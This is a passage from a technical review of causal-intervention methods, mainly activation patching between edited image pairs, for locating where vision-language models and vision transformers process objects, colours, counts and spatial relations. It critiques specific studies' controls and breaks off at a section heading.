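LLaVA's layer 16 is among the middle layers already identified using NOTICE's real photographs and pixel noise. The three corruptions have little in common except that each changes the answer, so their agreement is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one of them.

The claim that LLaVA handles objects earlier than attributes is less secure. The two ranges overlap, and Wang and colleagues give no measure of uncertainty for them. The edits also differ in more than the concept. Replacing a dog changes the whole shape in the region, while recolouring a shirt does not, and by the researchers' measure of feature similarity, edits to actions change the image encoder's features more than edits to colours do. Objects might therefore appear earlier because their edits are larger. Comparing object and colour edits that change the same number of tokens by a similar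 amount would help to settle this.

A higher score also doesn't show that a state favors the correct answer, because a state that raises the logits of "yes" and "no" together raises the score too. The animal detector in the toy model poses the same problem. Each question supplies its own wrong answer, so the logit difference could have been used with no extra work.

### Rescaling the attention heads

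V-SEAM's most widely usable result is an improvement in accuracy, but it relies on attention heads that Wang and colleagues found using only the original photographs. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the edited pictures led to the right components. To find the heads, they masked one at a time, replacing its output with the average output of the other heads in its layer, and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. "Positive" heads are those whose masking lowers this probability most on questions the model gets right. "Negative" heads are those whose masking raises it most on questions the model gets wrong.

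They then multiplied each positive head's output by 1 + λ and each negative head's output by 1 − λ, where λ ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the head's measured effect. The table gives average accuracy on the GQA questions.

| Change to the model | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.72% | 87.04% |
| Remove ten random heads | 84.57% | 87.29% |
| Remove the top ten positive heads | 82.34% | 82.26% |
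| Remove the top ten negative heads | 88.51% | 90.85% |
| Rescale both groups | 89.48% | 91.65% |

The gain in LLaVA is real, but the images edited with PowerPaint did not contribute to it. The researchers also chose the heads using the same questions they later tested on. When they used LLaVA's heads on other datasets, POPE and COCO-QA, the gain shrank from 4.8 points to between 0.8 and 1.9.

Removing the negative heads accounts for about four fifths of LLaVA's gain on GQA. Three of these heads, head 11 in layers 29, 30 and 31, are among the top negative heads for all seven types of question. Because they are so close to the output and act the same way for colours, animals and actions, they may affect LLaVA's bias towards "yes" or "no" more than how it processes images. Results on POPE give this some support. On the adversarial part of POPE, rescaling raised the share of present objects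 that LLaVA found from 76.7% to 79.5%, but the accuracy figures imply that wrong "yes" answers about absent objects also rose, from roughly 10% to 11%.

The positive heads look more like components that extract information from the image. For questions about animals, LLaVA's ten positive heads put 83.8% of their attention inside the object's bounding box, compared with 7.1% for its ten negative heads. This is further evidence against NOTICE's claim that self-attention in LLaVA does not ground words in the image.

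### Patching between newer edited images

Wang and colleagues used a mask and a local inpainting model. Newer editors, such as Qwen-Image and Gemini's image model, take a picture and a plain-language instruction and return a complete new picture. They need no mask, but they may also change the background.

*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* uses generative editing to make 60 image pairs in which a local change reverses whether an action is safe. For example, one pair shows two versions of a traffic light with the question "Can I cross the light now?" A mask marks the intended edit in each pair, but 46 of the 60 pairs also differ outside the mask. Two annotators approved every pair, but they checked whether the images had the right meaning, which does not catch small changes to a pavement or a sky.

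These differences make one result hard to interpret. Restoring the visual tokens over the edited region generally recovered less than the full safety verdict, even in early layers. The rest could lie in other tokens that took up information about the traffic light inside the image encoder, or in the accidental changes to the background. Rerunning the test on the 14 clean pairs would separate these explanations, but only about four to six of them would remain for each model if they were filtered at the same rates as the full set. The researchers kept only pairs that a model judged correctly in both versions, which left 25 pairs for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 15 for InternVL3-8B and 25 for Gemma-3-12B.

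The results at the last token probably depend much less on the quality of the edits. The researchers averaged the difference between the safe and unsafe last-token states over all the other pairs and added this average to the pair being tested. In late layers, this shifted the verdict about as well as patching in the pair's own state did. The last token in those layers seems to hold a general verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", whatever caused it. A flawed edit could change which verdict the model reaches, but it probably wouldn't much change the layer at which the verdict appears at the last token.

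### Reacting to the edit instead of the concept

Traces of the generator are a worse problem than mismatched backgrounds in that averaging over more pairs does not remove their effect. Suppose the toy model has a feature that is 1 when part of the picture has a generator's texture. The feature is 0 in every clean photograph and 1 in every edited one, so the difference is the same in every pair. If the feature lowers the logit of the clean answer, restoring its clean value will make it appear to help recognise puppies.

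One remedy is to pass the unedited picture through the same model that made the edit, so that both pictures carry its traces. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) does this with Gemini, using an instruction to reproduce the scene and keep the object, lighting and camera angle. A difference between the edited and unedited sets is then more likely to come from the edit itself. The paper studies how models answer and does not use patching, but the method would carry over directly.

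Another way is to measure how much the editing traces matter. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a control in which the editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, is told to preserve the picture. On 500 pictures, this empty edit changed Qwen3.5-9B's answer in 3.6% of cases, and in 8.0% when the model reasoned step by step first. It changed the answer probabilities much less than removing an object with the same editor did. Most of the effect of removing an object therefore comes from the missing object, at least in that model.

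A small rate of accidental flips matters more once researchers keep only the pairs that flip. Suppose the generator's traces alone would flip the answer for 3.6% of pictures, and the real edits flip it for 50%. Up to 7% of the kept pairs could then be accidents, or up to 18% if the real edits flipped only 20%. V-SEAM's filter removes most failed edits, since an edit that left the shirt black will seldom change the answer. But it doesn't separate flips caused by the shirt's new color from flips caused by the way the editor drew the shirt.

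The direction in which an edit flips the answer offers a clue to whether the model is responding to the object or to flaws in the edit. On the part of POPE with common objects, LLaVA missed 23% of the objects that were present but wrongly reported only about 5% of those that were absent. A model that leans toward "no" in this way may switch from "yes" to "no" merely because a redrawn chair looks odd, whereas switching from "no" to "yes" takes some positive sign of the object. Wang and colleagues balanced the two answers in their question set, so they could split the patching results by direction and see whether the same layers appear in both.

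Patching could also use the empty edit as the corrupted input. States with a large effect in this test respond to the editor's traces. The effect would have to be left unscaled, because the clean and corrupted answers would be nearly the same. Neither Wang and colleagues nor *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* reports such a control.

### Checking edits automatically

Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, replaced part of the human inspection with measurement. They edit something that a model cites in explaining its answer, then check whether the answer and explanation still fit the picture. Before using an edit, they locate the target object with a detector and SAM 2, align the two pictures, and mark each pixel as changed or unchanged by its colour and local structure. They then compute

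r_in = share of changed pixels inside the mask

r_out = share of changed pixels outside the mask

and accept the edit if r_in is above 10% and r_out is below 30%. If an edit fails, they try once more, which rescues about 20% of the failures, and they exclude the rest.

These limits would be too loose for patching. If an object covers 20 of LLaVA's 576 visual tokens, an edit could pass after changing 10% of the object's area (two tokens) and nearly 30% of the background (about 167 tokens). A patching study could keep the method but lower the limit on background change, or restore the original pixels outside the mask.

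Ding and colleagues also tested whether their results depend on the editor. With one language model choosing the concepts and judging the answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.61 for consistency on pictures edited by Gemini Image and 0.60 on those edited by FLUX.2. With another judge, the scores were 0.53 and 0.54. Changing the editor mattered much less than changing the judge. This suggests that average behaviour does not depend on the particular editor, although behaviour on individual pictures could still differ. For patching, the equivalent test would be to compare the heads identified using each editor's pictures.

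Even careful checks leave a biased sample, because some edits are easier to make than others. In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), Qwen-Image-3.0 succeeded on 4,396 of 5,079 edits (86.6%), and the instructions had already ruled out details too small to see and edits that would leave two plausible answers. The researchers who used Gemini suspect that generators are biased towards familiar attributes and arrangements, though their rejections also include ambiguous and poor-quality pictures. The surviving pairs will therefore tend to show large, ordinary objects, and patching with them may not identify the layers that handle small or unusual objects.

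### Recolouring without a generator

Some edits don't need a generative model. For *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky and colleagues recoloured objects by shifting the hue inside an outline from SAM 2. This avoids the background blur caused by a VAE and adds no generated texture to the object. They chose colours that are unusual for the object and easy to tell from the original.

The recoloured pictures seem about as easy for the models to interpret as the originals. LLaVA-NeXT named the object's colour correctly in 82.1% of the original pictures and 81.7% of the recoloured ones. Accuracy dropped by 1.6 points for Qwen2-VL and 4.2 points for Janus-Pro.

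Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, patched between these pictures in nine models. They ran each model on a picture of a blue banana, inserted states from its run on a yellow one, and counted how often the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow". They patched at the layer where the model starts to favour the colour in the picture over the usual colour. Replacing the states at every position changed 60% to 84% of answers, while replacing only the last token's state changed 0% to 1%. They conclude that patching the last token, which is common in language models, does not work for vision-language models.

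That conclusion is too broad. Replacing the activations at every position in one layer makes all later layers repeat the yellow banana's run, so it should restore that run's answer at any layer and is weak evidence about this one. The failure of last-token patching may also depend on the layer, since in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* patching the last token affected the safety verdicts, but only late in the network.

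The comparison between image tokens and text tokens is more useful. Replacing only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers. Replacing only the image tokens produced 97% to 101% of the full effect in seven models, but 70% in Qwen2-VL-7B and 81% in InternVL2-8B. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the two exceptions to architecture and report that they disappear in larger versions of both models. But these two models also had the deepest crossover layers, 71% and 66% of the way through the network, compared with 57% and 37% in the larger versions. Some of the colour information may have left the image tokens by the later layers. Patching the two small models at 40% depth would test whether size is a factor.

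A blue banana is unusual as well as blue, so patching between it and a yellow one also picks up how the model responds to images that contradict what it learned in training. Editing between two ordinary alternatives, such as a black car and a white one, avoids this. Hue shifts barely affect white, grey or black surfaces, and they cannot replace one thing with another, such as sand with a chair.

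## Objects removed, swapped or mirrored

A program that draws a scene from a list of objects can delete, move or recolour one of them and leave every other pixel unchanged. Photographs don't allow this, and even a careful inpainting model alters the surroundings a little. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which traces how models answer questions about the object to the left or right of another, argues that causal analysis needs pairs of inputs that differ in exactly one factor. The researchers drew scenes by program to get such pairs.

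Drawn scenes also solve the alignment problem. The researcher decides where each object goes, so she can make it fill a whole number of patches. Only the tokens that cover the changed object then differ between the two runs at the input, so any difference in another token at a later layer must have come from that object.

### Deleting an object from a model that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to count the objects in a picture, from 1 to 10. The model, ViT-B/32, has 12 layers and divides a picture into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The pictures contained black squares one patch in size and black rectangles three patches long, so every patch was either completely black or completely empty. There were 100 pictures for each count. After training on three quarters of them, the model counted correctly in all the training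 and test pictures.

A vision transformer has a summary token, called CLS, in addition to its patch tokens. The classifier at the end of the network computes its answer from this token.

In the main example, the clean picture contains a square (A) and a rectangle (B), and the model answers 2. When Huang and Chang deleted B, the model answered 1. They then copied groups of tokens between the two runs, one layer at a time, and tracked the logit for "2" minus the logit for "1".

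| Tokens copied | Direction | Effect on the answer | Layers where it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object B | clean into corrupted | 1 becomes 2 | early |
| Empty patches where B had been | corrupted into clean | 2 becomes 1 | early |
| Object A | clean into corrupted | 1 becomes 2 | middle |
| Object A | corrupted into clean | 2 becomes 1 | middle |
| CLS | clean into corrupted | 1 becomes 2 | final |
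| CLS | corrupted into clean | 2 becomes 1 | final |

The first two rows are easy to explain. In early layers, each token still mainly represents its own patch, so copying B's tokens has nearly the same effect as drawing the rectangle back in. In later layers, the information about B has spread elsewhere, so changing B's own tokens no longer has much effect.

Object A is the same black square in the same place in both pictures, and its token is identical in both runs before the first attention layer. Surprisingly, by the middle layers, copying that token from one run to the other changes the count. Only B could have made A's token differ, so the token must have picked up information about B or the total. This conclusion would not follow from two photographs, because differences in lighting or background could also change A's token.

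Huang and Chang also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the count from a single token's state. In the early layers, the probes did poorly on every kind of token. In the middle layers, their accuracy on object tokens rose steadily but remained far from reliable, while their accuracy on CLS jumped to over 90%. Accuracy on object tokens passed 90% only in the final layers. These results don't match the patching results. Patching object tokens changes the answer in the middle layers, where probes predict the count from them only weakly, but has no effect in the final layers, where probes predict it well. Patching CLS has no effect until the final layers, even though probes can predict the count from it by the middle layers.

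They tentatively suggest that attention reads from the object tokens in the middle layers and keeps writing to CLS until the late layers. If so, attention overwrites a CLS token copied in at a middle layer, because all the other tokens in that run still come from a picture with the wrong number of objects. A restored question word in BLIP has the same problem. Copying CLS and the object tokens together at a middle layer would test this.

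The gap between the probing and patching results at the object tokens may be smaller than it looks. The probe has to distinguish ten counts, while the patch only has to shift the output between 1 and 2. A token that encodes "there is something else in the picture" would be enough to shift the output, but not to identify most of the counts. The probes may also have had too few examples. If Huang and Chang used the same split as for fine-tuning, they trained each probe on about 750 tokens with 768 dimensions each, so a probe could fit the training set without learning to count.

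Their larger scenes suggest that the middle-layer tokens carry only a rough signal. One clean picture contained a rectangle and two squares. When they deleted both squares, restoring the rectangle's tokens raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) but never to 3. When they deleted the rectangle instead, restoring the two squares' tokens raised the answer from 2 to the correct 3 at layers 6 to 9. In a scene with four objects, they deleted everything except the rectangle. Restoring the tokens of the rectangle and one square gave 3 at layers 6 and 7, and 1 again from layer 9. Restoring those of the rectangle and any two squares never gave 4. They found the same general pattern across 20 pairs.

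Even an exact deletion changes more than one feature. Removing B lowers the count by one, but it also removes three of the four black patches and the only rectangle. A copied token could therefore carry the amount of black rather than the count, since the two rise together in these pictures. Replacing a rectangle with three separate squares would change the count without changing the black area.

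### Changing one shape in a drawn scene

Huang and Chang had to teach their model the task, but the main experiments in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* use an existing vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, as it is. The pictures show coloured shapes on a white background, each in a cell of a 3 by 3 grid, with six kinds of shape and six colours. The researchers built pairs of pictures for three tasks. For recognition, the second picture has a different shape in the same place and colour. For localization, the same shape moves to another side of the picture. For relations, a second shape sits in the centre, and the outer shape moves to a different side of it. The question is the same for both pictures in a pair.

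As in their test with random pixels, they replaced the states of the question's words at every layer, this time with states from the run on the other picture. The image tokens and the question words then support different answers.

| Task | Pictures | How the second picture differs | Pairs | Answer follows the image tokens | Answer follows the question words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | drawn | another shape | 200 | 100% | 0% |
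| Recognition | natural | another photograph | 61 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Relations | drawn | one shape moves | 200 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Relations | natural | mirrored | 959 | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Localization | drawn | the shape moves | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Localization | natural | mirrored | 1,770 | 10.1% | 89.9% |

Patching one layer at a time shows that the answer in the relations task depends first on the image tokens and then, in the middle layers, on the question words. By then, patching the image has no effect. In the recognition task, patching the question words has no effect at any layer, so the last token seems to get the shape directly from the image tokens. The researchers call the first pathway text-mediated and the second direct.

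The choice of pathway was the same in the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model, but it depended on the form of the question. When the question listed the possible answers, recognition also went partly through the question words. NOTICE always listed two options, so its findings at the option words in BLIP may not carry over to open questions.

Localization is the only task where drawn and natural pictures give different results. The researchers suggest that natural scenes contain other objects, so the model first has to find the one that the question names. The corruption could also explain the difference, since the drawn pairs move one shape and the natural pairs mirror the whole picture. The drawn pairs partly test this, because all six shapes look the same in a mirror, so moving a shape from the left cell to the right one gives exactly the mirrored picture. If the researchers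 spread the moves evenly over the four positions, about 33 of the 200 pairs were mirror images, and the answer followed the image tokens in all 200. Mirroring alone is therefore probably not the cause. Adding distracting shapes to the drawn scenes one at a time would test the researchers' explanation directly. That explanation may not hold for every model, because in LLaVA-1.5 the question words carried the location in drawn scenes too.

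### Mirrored photographs

For relations and localization, each natural pair consists of a photograph and its mirror image, with a question whose answer is "left" or "right". The researchers kept a pair only if the model answered correctly for both images.

Checking the model's answers to both versions of each pair guards against bias. A model that always says "left" gets exactly one version of every pair right, so a filter that checked only the original picture would keep half of the pairs. The model would give the same answer to both versions of those pairs, leaving no difference in answer for a patch to transfer. Qwen3-VL-4B answered both versions correctly in 1,770 of the 1,908 localization pairs. Its accuracy figures imply that it got one version right in about 124 of the 138 rejected pairs, so checking only the original would have let in roughly half of those 124.

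The rule can discard many pairs when the model is weaker. In the smallest dataset, which has 37 pairs, LLaVA-1.5 answered 73.0% of the questions correctly, so between 17 and 27 pairs remained, depending on how the errors were distributed across pairs. The researchers also conclude that mirroring makes the questions no harder. This is plausible, but their accuracy figures pool the original and mirrored pictures, so they cannot confirm it.

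A horizontal flip moves nearly every patch, which is a serious drawback for patching image tokens. In LLaVA's grid of 24 columns, the flip reverses the order of the columns. Because the number of columns is even, every patch moves, by an average of 12 columns, or half the width of the image. Copying a single image token at the same position therefore brings in a different part of the scene, as it would with two unrelated photographs.

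The researchers avoided this by copying all the image tokens at once, but that replaces the whole picture, so the experiment can't show which part of it matters. The question words and the last token occupy the same positions in both runs, so patching them doesn't raise the original problem. The evidence for the text-mediated pathway comes largely from these patches.

A researcher could also copy each state to its mirrored position. The state for a dog would then replace the state at the dog's position, but it would still encode the side where the dog stood in the other picture. If the answer changed, the model would be relying on a location recorded in the state itself, regardless of the token's place in the sequence.

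Another option is to swap two objects and keep the rest of the scene the same. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) does this with drawn scenes and with photographs from the What's Up benchmark. The swap let the researchers patch only the tokens inside the two objects' bounding boxes, or the strips of the image that run through them.

The words that matter also depend on what differs between the pictures. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) exchanges states first between mirrored pictures, then between two pictures whose objects are in the same places but have different colours. In a worked example of the second kind, exchanging the state of the word "backpack" had no effect, because the backpack was in the same place in both pictures. Exchanging the states of the colour words changed the model's answer scores in the intermediate layers. The researchers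 infer that a colour word takes on the location where the model detects that colour, and that the model matches it to the location stored at the object word.

### Swaps where both pictures have the same answer

With exact control over the images, researchers can run an experiment that would be hard to interpret with matched photographs. The two images can have the same answer, yet patching between them can still be expected to change the model's answer.

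Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, swapped the positions of two objects to separate where an object is from what it looks like. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B a picture of two coloured shapes and an unfinished caption. For example, the clean picture might show a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, with the caption "This is an image with a red square and a". The model should continue with "blue". In the second picture, the shapes have swapped places, but the correct continuation is still "blue".

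Assouel and colleagues copied the output of one attention head at a time, at the last token of the caption, from the second run into the clean one. A head that carries the colour of the missing object carries "blue" in both runs, so copying its output should change nothing. A head that carries the location of the missing object carries "left" in the second run. Copying that output into the clean run should direct the model to the left, where the red square is, and change the answer to "red". Neither run gives that answer, so the patch can't produce it just by copying the second run's answer.

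In a second condition, the red square stays in place and a new object, say a green triangle, replaces the blue circle. Now the location of the missing object is the same in both runs and its colour is different, so heads that retrieve the colour should turn the answer to "green". They scored both conditions by

score = [logit(expected) − logit(original)] in the patched run − [logit(expected) − logit(original)] in the clean run

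In results averaged over 50 samples per condition, the heads that carry location were mainly in layers 18 to 21, and those that retrieve colour were mainly in layers 21 to 27. This order makes sense, because the model first identifies the location it has yet to describe and then retrieves what is there. The five strongest location heads attended mostly to the words describing the previous object, and the five strongest colour heads attended mostly to the target's image patches.

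They then tested the idea without copying from a swapped picture. An attention head finds relevant tokens by comparing a query vector with a key vector at each token. From many pictures with four objects, they computed the average difference between the keys at two positions, then added it to one object's keys and subtracted it from the other's. If the keys contain a location label, this should make the model report the wrong object's colour. The model did so in 93% to 99% of cases when they changed the keys in layers 21 to 28, but far less often when they changed only the earlier layers or all layers. Changing all layers may have worked less well because earlier heads use the same keys for other purposes. This is good evidence for the two steps, though it comes from one model and very simple pictures.

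Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, used the same method to separate colour from shape. They fine-tuned vision transformers to judge whether two objects are identical, using 16 shapes in 16 colours. Each object fitted inside one patch or exactly four, depending on the model. For example, one picture contains an orange cross and a brown cross, so the correct answer is "different". The source picture contains a brown object, and its correct answer is also "different". Copying only the colour brown into the model's representation of the orange cross should make the two crosses identical and change the answer to "same".

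Copying the object's whole state would copy its shape as well as its colour. Lepori and colleagues therefore used distributed alignment search to find the directions within the state that carry only colour, and did the same for shape. This worked in the first few of the 12 layers of a CLIP model, but from layer 5 it did no better than chance. Layer 5 comes just before the model shifts from processing each object separately to comparing them, since attention between the two objects peaks at layer 6.

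This method searches for directions that change the answer, so it might find ones that the model doesn't normally use. As a control, Lepori and colleagues copied from the wrong object in the source picture, and the effect fell to chance. This rules out a general signal spread over all the objects.

In Lepori and colleagues' harder task, each picture contains two pairs of objects, and the model judges whether both pairs show the same relation. In about half of the examples, the source picture already had the overall answer that the patch should produce, so copying that answer would work as well as copying the colour. They think this may be why success stayed near 50% in the deeper layers.

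### Photographs assembled from layers

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, made exact edits to more photographic images by using datasets that other researchers had assembled from layers. Waterbirds, for example, places cut-out birds on photographs of land or water, and UrbanCars combines a car, a background and a second object that might accompany a city or country car. With the separate layers, Wang and Lu could put a new background behind the same bird, or remove the second object and show what lay beneath it. They required the average change outside the edited region to stay within one brightness step out of 255.

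They fine-tuned two image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, on these pictures. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, so the classifiers learn to use the background as a cue. They kept a pair if removing the cue lowered the logit of the predicted class by at least 0.5. At one layer at a time, they replaced the states at the cue's position with those from the edited picture and computed

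withdrawability = [logit(original) − logit(patched)] / [logit(original) − logit(cue removed)]

A value of 1 means the patch undoes the cue's whole effect. The value fell with depth, and for 86% to 93% of the pairs it stayed at or below 0.2 for at least three layers in a row. Wang and Lu call this lock-in. The median pair reached it between 57% and 66% of the way through the network, depending on the model and dataset. Similarly, object B's own tokens mattered only in the early layers of the counting model.

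For the transformer, some loss of control is inevitable. The patch never includes CLS, and a standard vision transformer computes its answer from CLS, so replacing patch tokens after the last layer can't change the output. Only the depth of the transformer's lock-in is therefore informative. ResNet-50 usually averages all positions at the end, so its lock-in is better evidence that the cue's influence had moved to other parts of the picture.

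Wang and Lu ran the control that the inpainting studies lacked, replacing a background with another of the same kind, such as land with different land, to repeat the edit without removing the cue. Neither this nor replacing states at random positions reproduced the pattern. Widening the patched region made lock-in come later but did not eliminate it, so the exact depth of lock-in depends on how much of the picture the patch covers.

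They also measured how much the result depends on the choice of corrupted picture. They replaced the same background twice, once with one of the opposite kind and once with one drawn at random from the whole pool. Across 2,312 pictures, the two lock-in depths had a rank correlation of 0.79, so pictures that lock in early with one replacement tend to do so with the other. The depth for a single picture is only approximate, though. The median difference was 0.11 of the network's depth, a little over one layer in a 12-layer transformer, and for 14.3% of the pictures the difference was more than 0.20. The comparison includes only pictures that reached lock-in under both replacements, and both replacements are real backgrounds, so it probably understates how much a noise or blur corruption would change the result.

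### Artificial scenes and fine-tuned models

The counting model learned its task from a few hundred pictures of black patches, so patching it shows how a network solves that task, perhaps by a method that would be useless for counting objects in natural photographs. This hardly matters for Huang and Chang's main claim, that information can be readable without being used and used while barely readable, because one clear example is enough to prove it. It matters more for the suggestion that counts travel from object tokens to CLS in vision transformers generally.

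To test how far their fine-tuned models' skill extended beyond drawn shapes, Lepori and colleagues rendered 1,024 realistic pictures of objects on a table in a sunlit room and ran the models on them without further training. The CLIP model's accuracy fell from 99.3% on drawn shapes to 93.9%. The four other pretrained models fell from 95.6–99.5% to 48.0–53.0%, which is chance. One of these, DINOv2, still showed roughly the same sequence on the realistic pictures, with attention first within objects and then between them, so a similar internal pattern can persist when a model no longer solves the task.

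Using the model without fine-tuning avoids the problem of fine-tuning, but the model may not cope with the drawings. In the pathways experiments, LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered 28.5% of the relations questions about drawings, where guessing gives 25%, and between 73.0% and 100% of the left/right questions about natural pictures. These results are not strictly comparable, because the questions about drawings also include "above" and "below". Still, few of LLaVA's drawn pairs can have passed the rule that both answers must be correct.

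A model may also be able to work around an intervention when the scene is simple but not when it is cluttered. In the pathways study, blocking attention from the question words to the image throughout Qwen3-VL-4B reduced accuracy on relations by 10.5 points for drawn scenes and 34.9 points for natural ones. Testing only drawn scenes would have led researchers to underestimate how much the model needs this attention.

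*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* moves from drawn squares to drawn shapes, then to pictures of real objects on a plain layout, with 100 pairs from each setting. It also merges pairs of What's Up photographs into 1,074 scenes, each with one shared object in the middle and another on each side. Merged photographs have visible joins and unnatural arrangements, but the objects have real texture and lighting, and the researcher still knows which patches each object covers.

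## The same image with different words

A researcher can also show the model the same photograph twice and change only the question. Every pixel is then the same in both runs, so there is no mismatched background, no texture from an image generator, and no object that moves from one patch to another. But patching can find only the parts of the computation that depend on the words.

### Replacing "this building"

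Basu and colleagues turned to this method after their noise experiment on LLaVA failed. As in that experiment, in the clean run LLaVA is shown a photograph of the Space Needle, is asked which city "this building" is in, and answers "Seattle". The corrupted run keeps the same photograph but replaces "this building" with "Taj Mahal". The question still makes sense, but the model no longer needs the picture to answer it, so the probability of "Seattle" should drop. The researchers then restored MLP or attention outputs as before, at one token position and across a few neighbouring layers at a time.

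Basu and colleagues adapted one of their question sets from the facts that Meng and colleagues had traced in GPT-2 XL, replacing each subject's name with a phrase such as "this venue" and finding a photograph of the subject. They could then compare LLaVA, which received the pictures, with LLaMA, a text-only model with the same language backbone, which received the original sentences. The MLPs that mattered were in layers 1 to 4 in LLaVA and layers 4 to 7 in LLaMA. Restoring one layer was enough in LLaVA, but LLaMA needed five at once. They conclude that vision-language models retrieve facts from earlier layers than language models do. For questions that add a condition in words, such as a film by "this director" from 2006, they had to restore at least six layers at once, and the effects extended into the middle layers.

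The early layers may do something simpler than retrieve facts. The Space Needle is still in the photograph during the corrupted run, so it may be enough for the restored outputs at layers 1 to 4 to bring back only the idea of "some building in the picture". Later layers could then identify the Space Needle from the photograph as usual, leading to the answer "Seattle". LLaMA's input has no photograph, so its restored states have to supply the building's identity. The two results may therefore locate different steps, and comparing the layer numbers would not show which model retrieves facts earlier.

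A third run could separate these explanations. The researcher would give LLaVA a photograph of the Eiffel Tower with the question about "this building", then copy the states from layers 1 to 4 of that run into the Taj Mahal run on the Space Needle photograph. An answer of "Paris" would mean that the early states carry the identity of the building, while "Seattle" would mean that they carry only the reference to the picture.

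Basu and colleagues supported their interpretation by editing the model. Changing the weights of one early MLP raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.07 to 0.82 on about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered incorrectly. But editing middle or late layers also worked to some extent, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) gives a different account of factual questions about pictures. It compared 14 vision-language models with their own language models, and 11 of them did worse when the facts depended on an image. Patching and probing in five models suggested that those with large drops recognised the entity in the picture too late to use their language model's recall mechanism, while the better ones recognised it early enough. Late recognition would be hard to explain if vision-language models generally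 looked up facts in their first four layers.

### Why patching the image tokens has no effect

In LLaVA and most models like it, the image tokens come before the question, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If h(t, ℓ) is the state of the token at position t after layer ℓ, then

h(t, ℓ) = F(h(1, ℓ−1), …, h(t, ℓ−1))

where F is the computation of that layer. Suppose the two questions first differ at position d. All the tokens before d enter the first layer with the same embeddings in both runs, so they leave it with the same states, and the same holds for every later layer. Copying one of these states from the clean run replaces a vector with an identical vector, and the patching effect is exactly zero. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* skips the positions before the changed word for this reason.

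LLaVA's 576 visual tokens all come before the question, so a heat map from this method is blank over the whole image, even if the answer depends entirely on the image. The method can show which question words and layers use the image, but not how the visual tokens represent the building.

Basu and colleagues therefore measured instead how much attention passes from each image token to the phrase "this building". The largest contributions came in the first attention layer, from the last 36 or so of the 576 tokens. Basu and colleagues suggest that these tokens may summarise the image information relevant to the question. But image tokens cannot attend to a question that comes after them, and before the first attention layer they have passed only through the image encoder and the adapter, neither of which receives the question. Any summary they hold at that point therefore cannot depend on the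 question. These tokens also cover only the bottom row and a half of the picture, and the building is unlikely to be there in every photograph.

The limit disappears if the question comes before the image. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) compared image-token states at layer 18 with the states that the same image produces on its own. When the question followed the image, the average cosine similarity was 0.91. The question cannot have caused that difference, so it probably came from other text placed before the image. When the question came first, the similarity fell to 0.86 on average and 0.62 at the lowest. Repeating the question after the image did not change the image states (similarity of 1.000 to the question-first states). A researcher could make image tokens patchable by putting the question first, but the model answers less accurately in that order. The paper's remedy is to ask the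 question both before and after the image, which might also work for patching.

Some models also let image tokens attend to the prompt. PaliGemma, which appears in the next experiment, already does this, and *Seeing is Understanding* (2025) proposes an attention scheme in which images and text can attend to each other.

Researchers can test what image tokens contain even when they cannot patch them. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder on ordinary photographs to redraw a picture from a vision-language model's final-layer image tokens. They gave three models pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. The models answered almost none of the counting questions correctly, but the redrawn animals also had the wrong number of legs in 93% to 98% of cases. The information had reached the last layer, but the models had failed to use it.

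### Pictures that contradict world knowledge

When the image stays the same, the two questions need different correct answers. One way to get them is to use an image that contradicts common knowledge. If the image shows a blue strawberry, the correct answer is "blue" when the question is about the color of this strawberry and "red" when it is about the color of strawberries in general.

Golovanevsky and colleagues made such pictures for *Pixels Versus Priors* by recolouring objects, and called the dataset Visual CounterFact. They started from objects with a well-known colour. Some came from a study in which people listed the typical features of things, and the researchers kept an object if at least 30% of people had named a particular colour. Others were object classes from two image datasets, for which GPT-4o supplied typical colours. GPT-4o also scored three candidate photographs of each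 object for colour, correctness and realism, and the researchers kept the best. This left 575 objects.

To choose the false colour, they prompted LLaVA-NeXT for the object's colour and picked at random from the five common colours it ranked least likely. For grey and black objects, which a hue shift barely changes, they wrote separate recolouring rules.

The dataset also has 877 pairs of pictures about size. Each pair shows two objects whose real sizes differ by a factor of ten or more, standing on the same dashed line. In one picture, the object that is larger in real life measures 250 pixels and the smaller one 80. In the other, the sizes are reversed, so a fly can appear bigger than a strawberry.

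The three models that Golovanevsky and colleagues tested named the colours of recoloured objects almost as well as those of the originals, but they had trouble with questions about the objects in general, such as what colour most strawberries are. On these questions, they scored 84% to 87% with the original pictures but only 38% to 47% with the recoloured ones, where they often gave the colour in the picture instead.

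### What is here and what is usual

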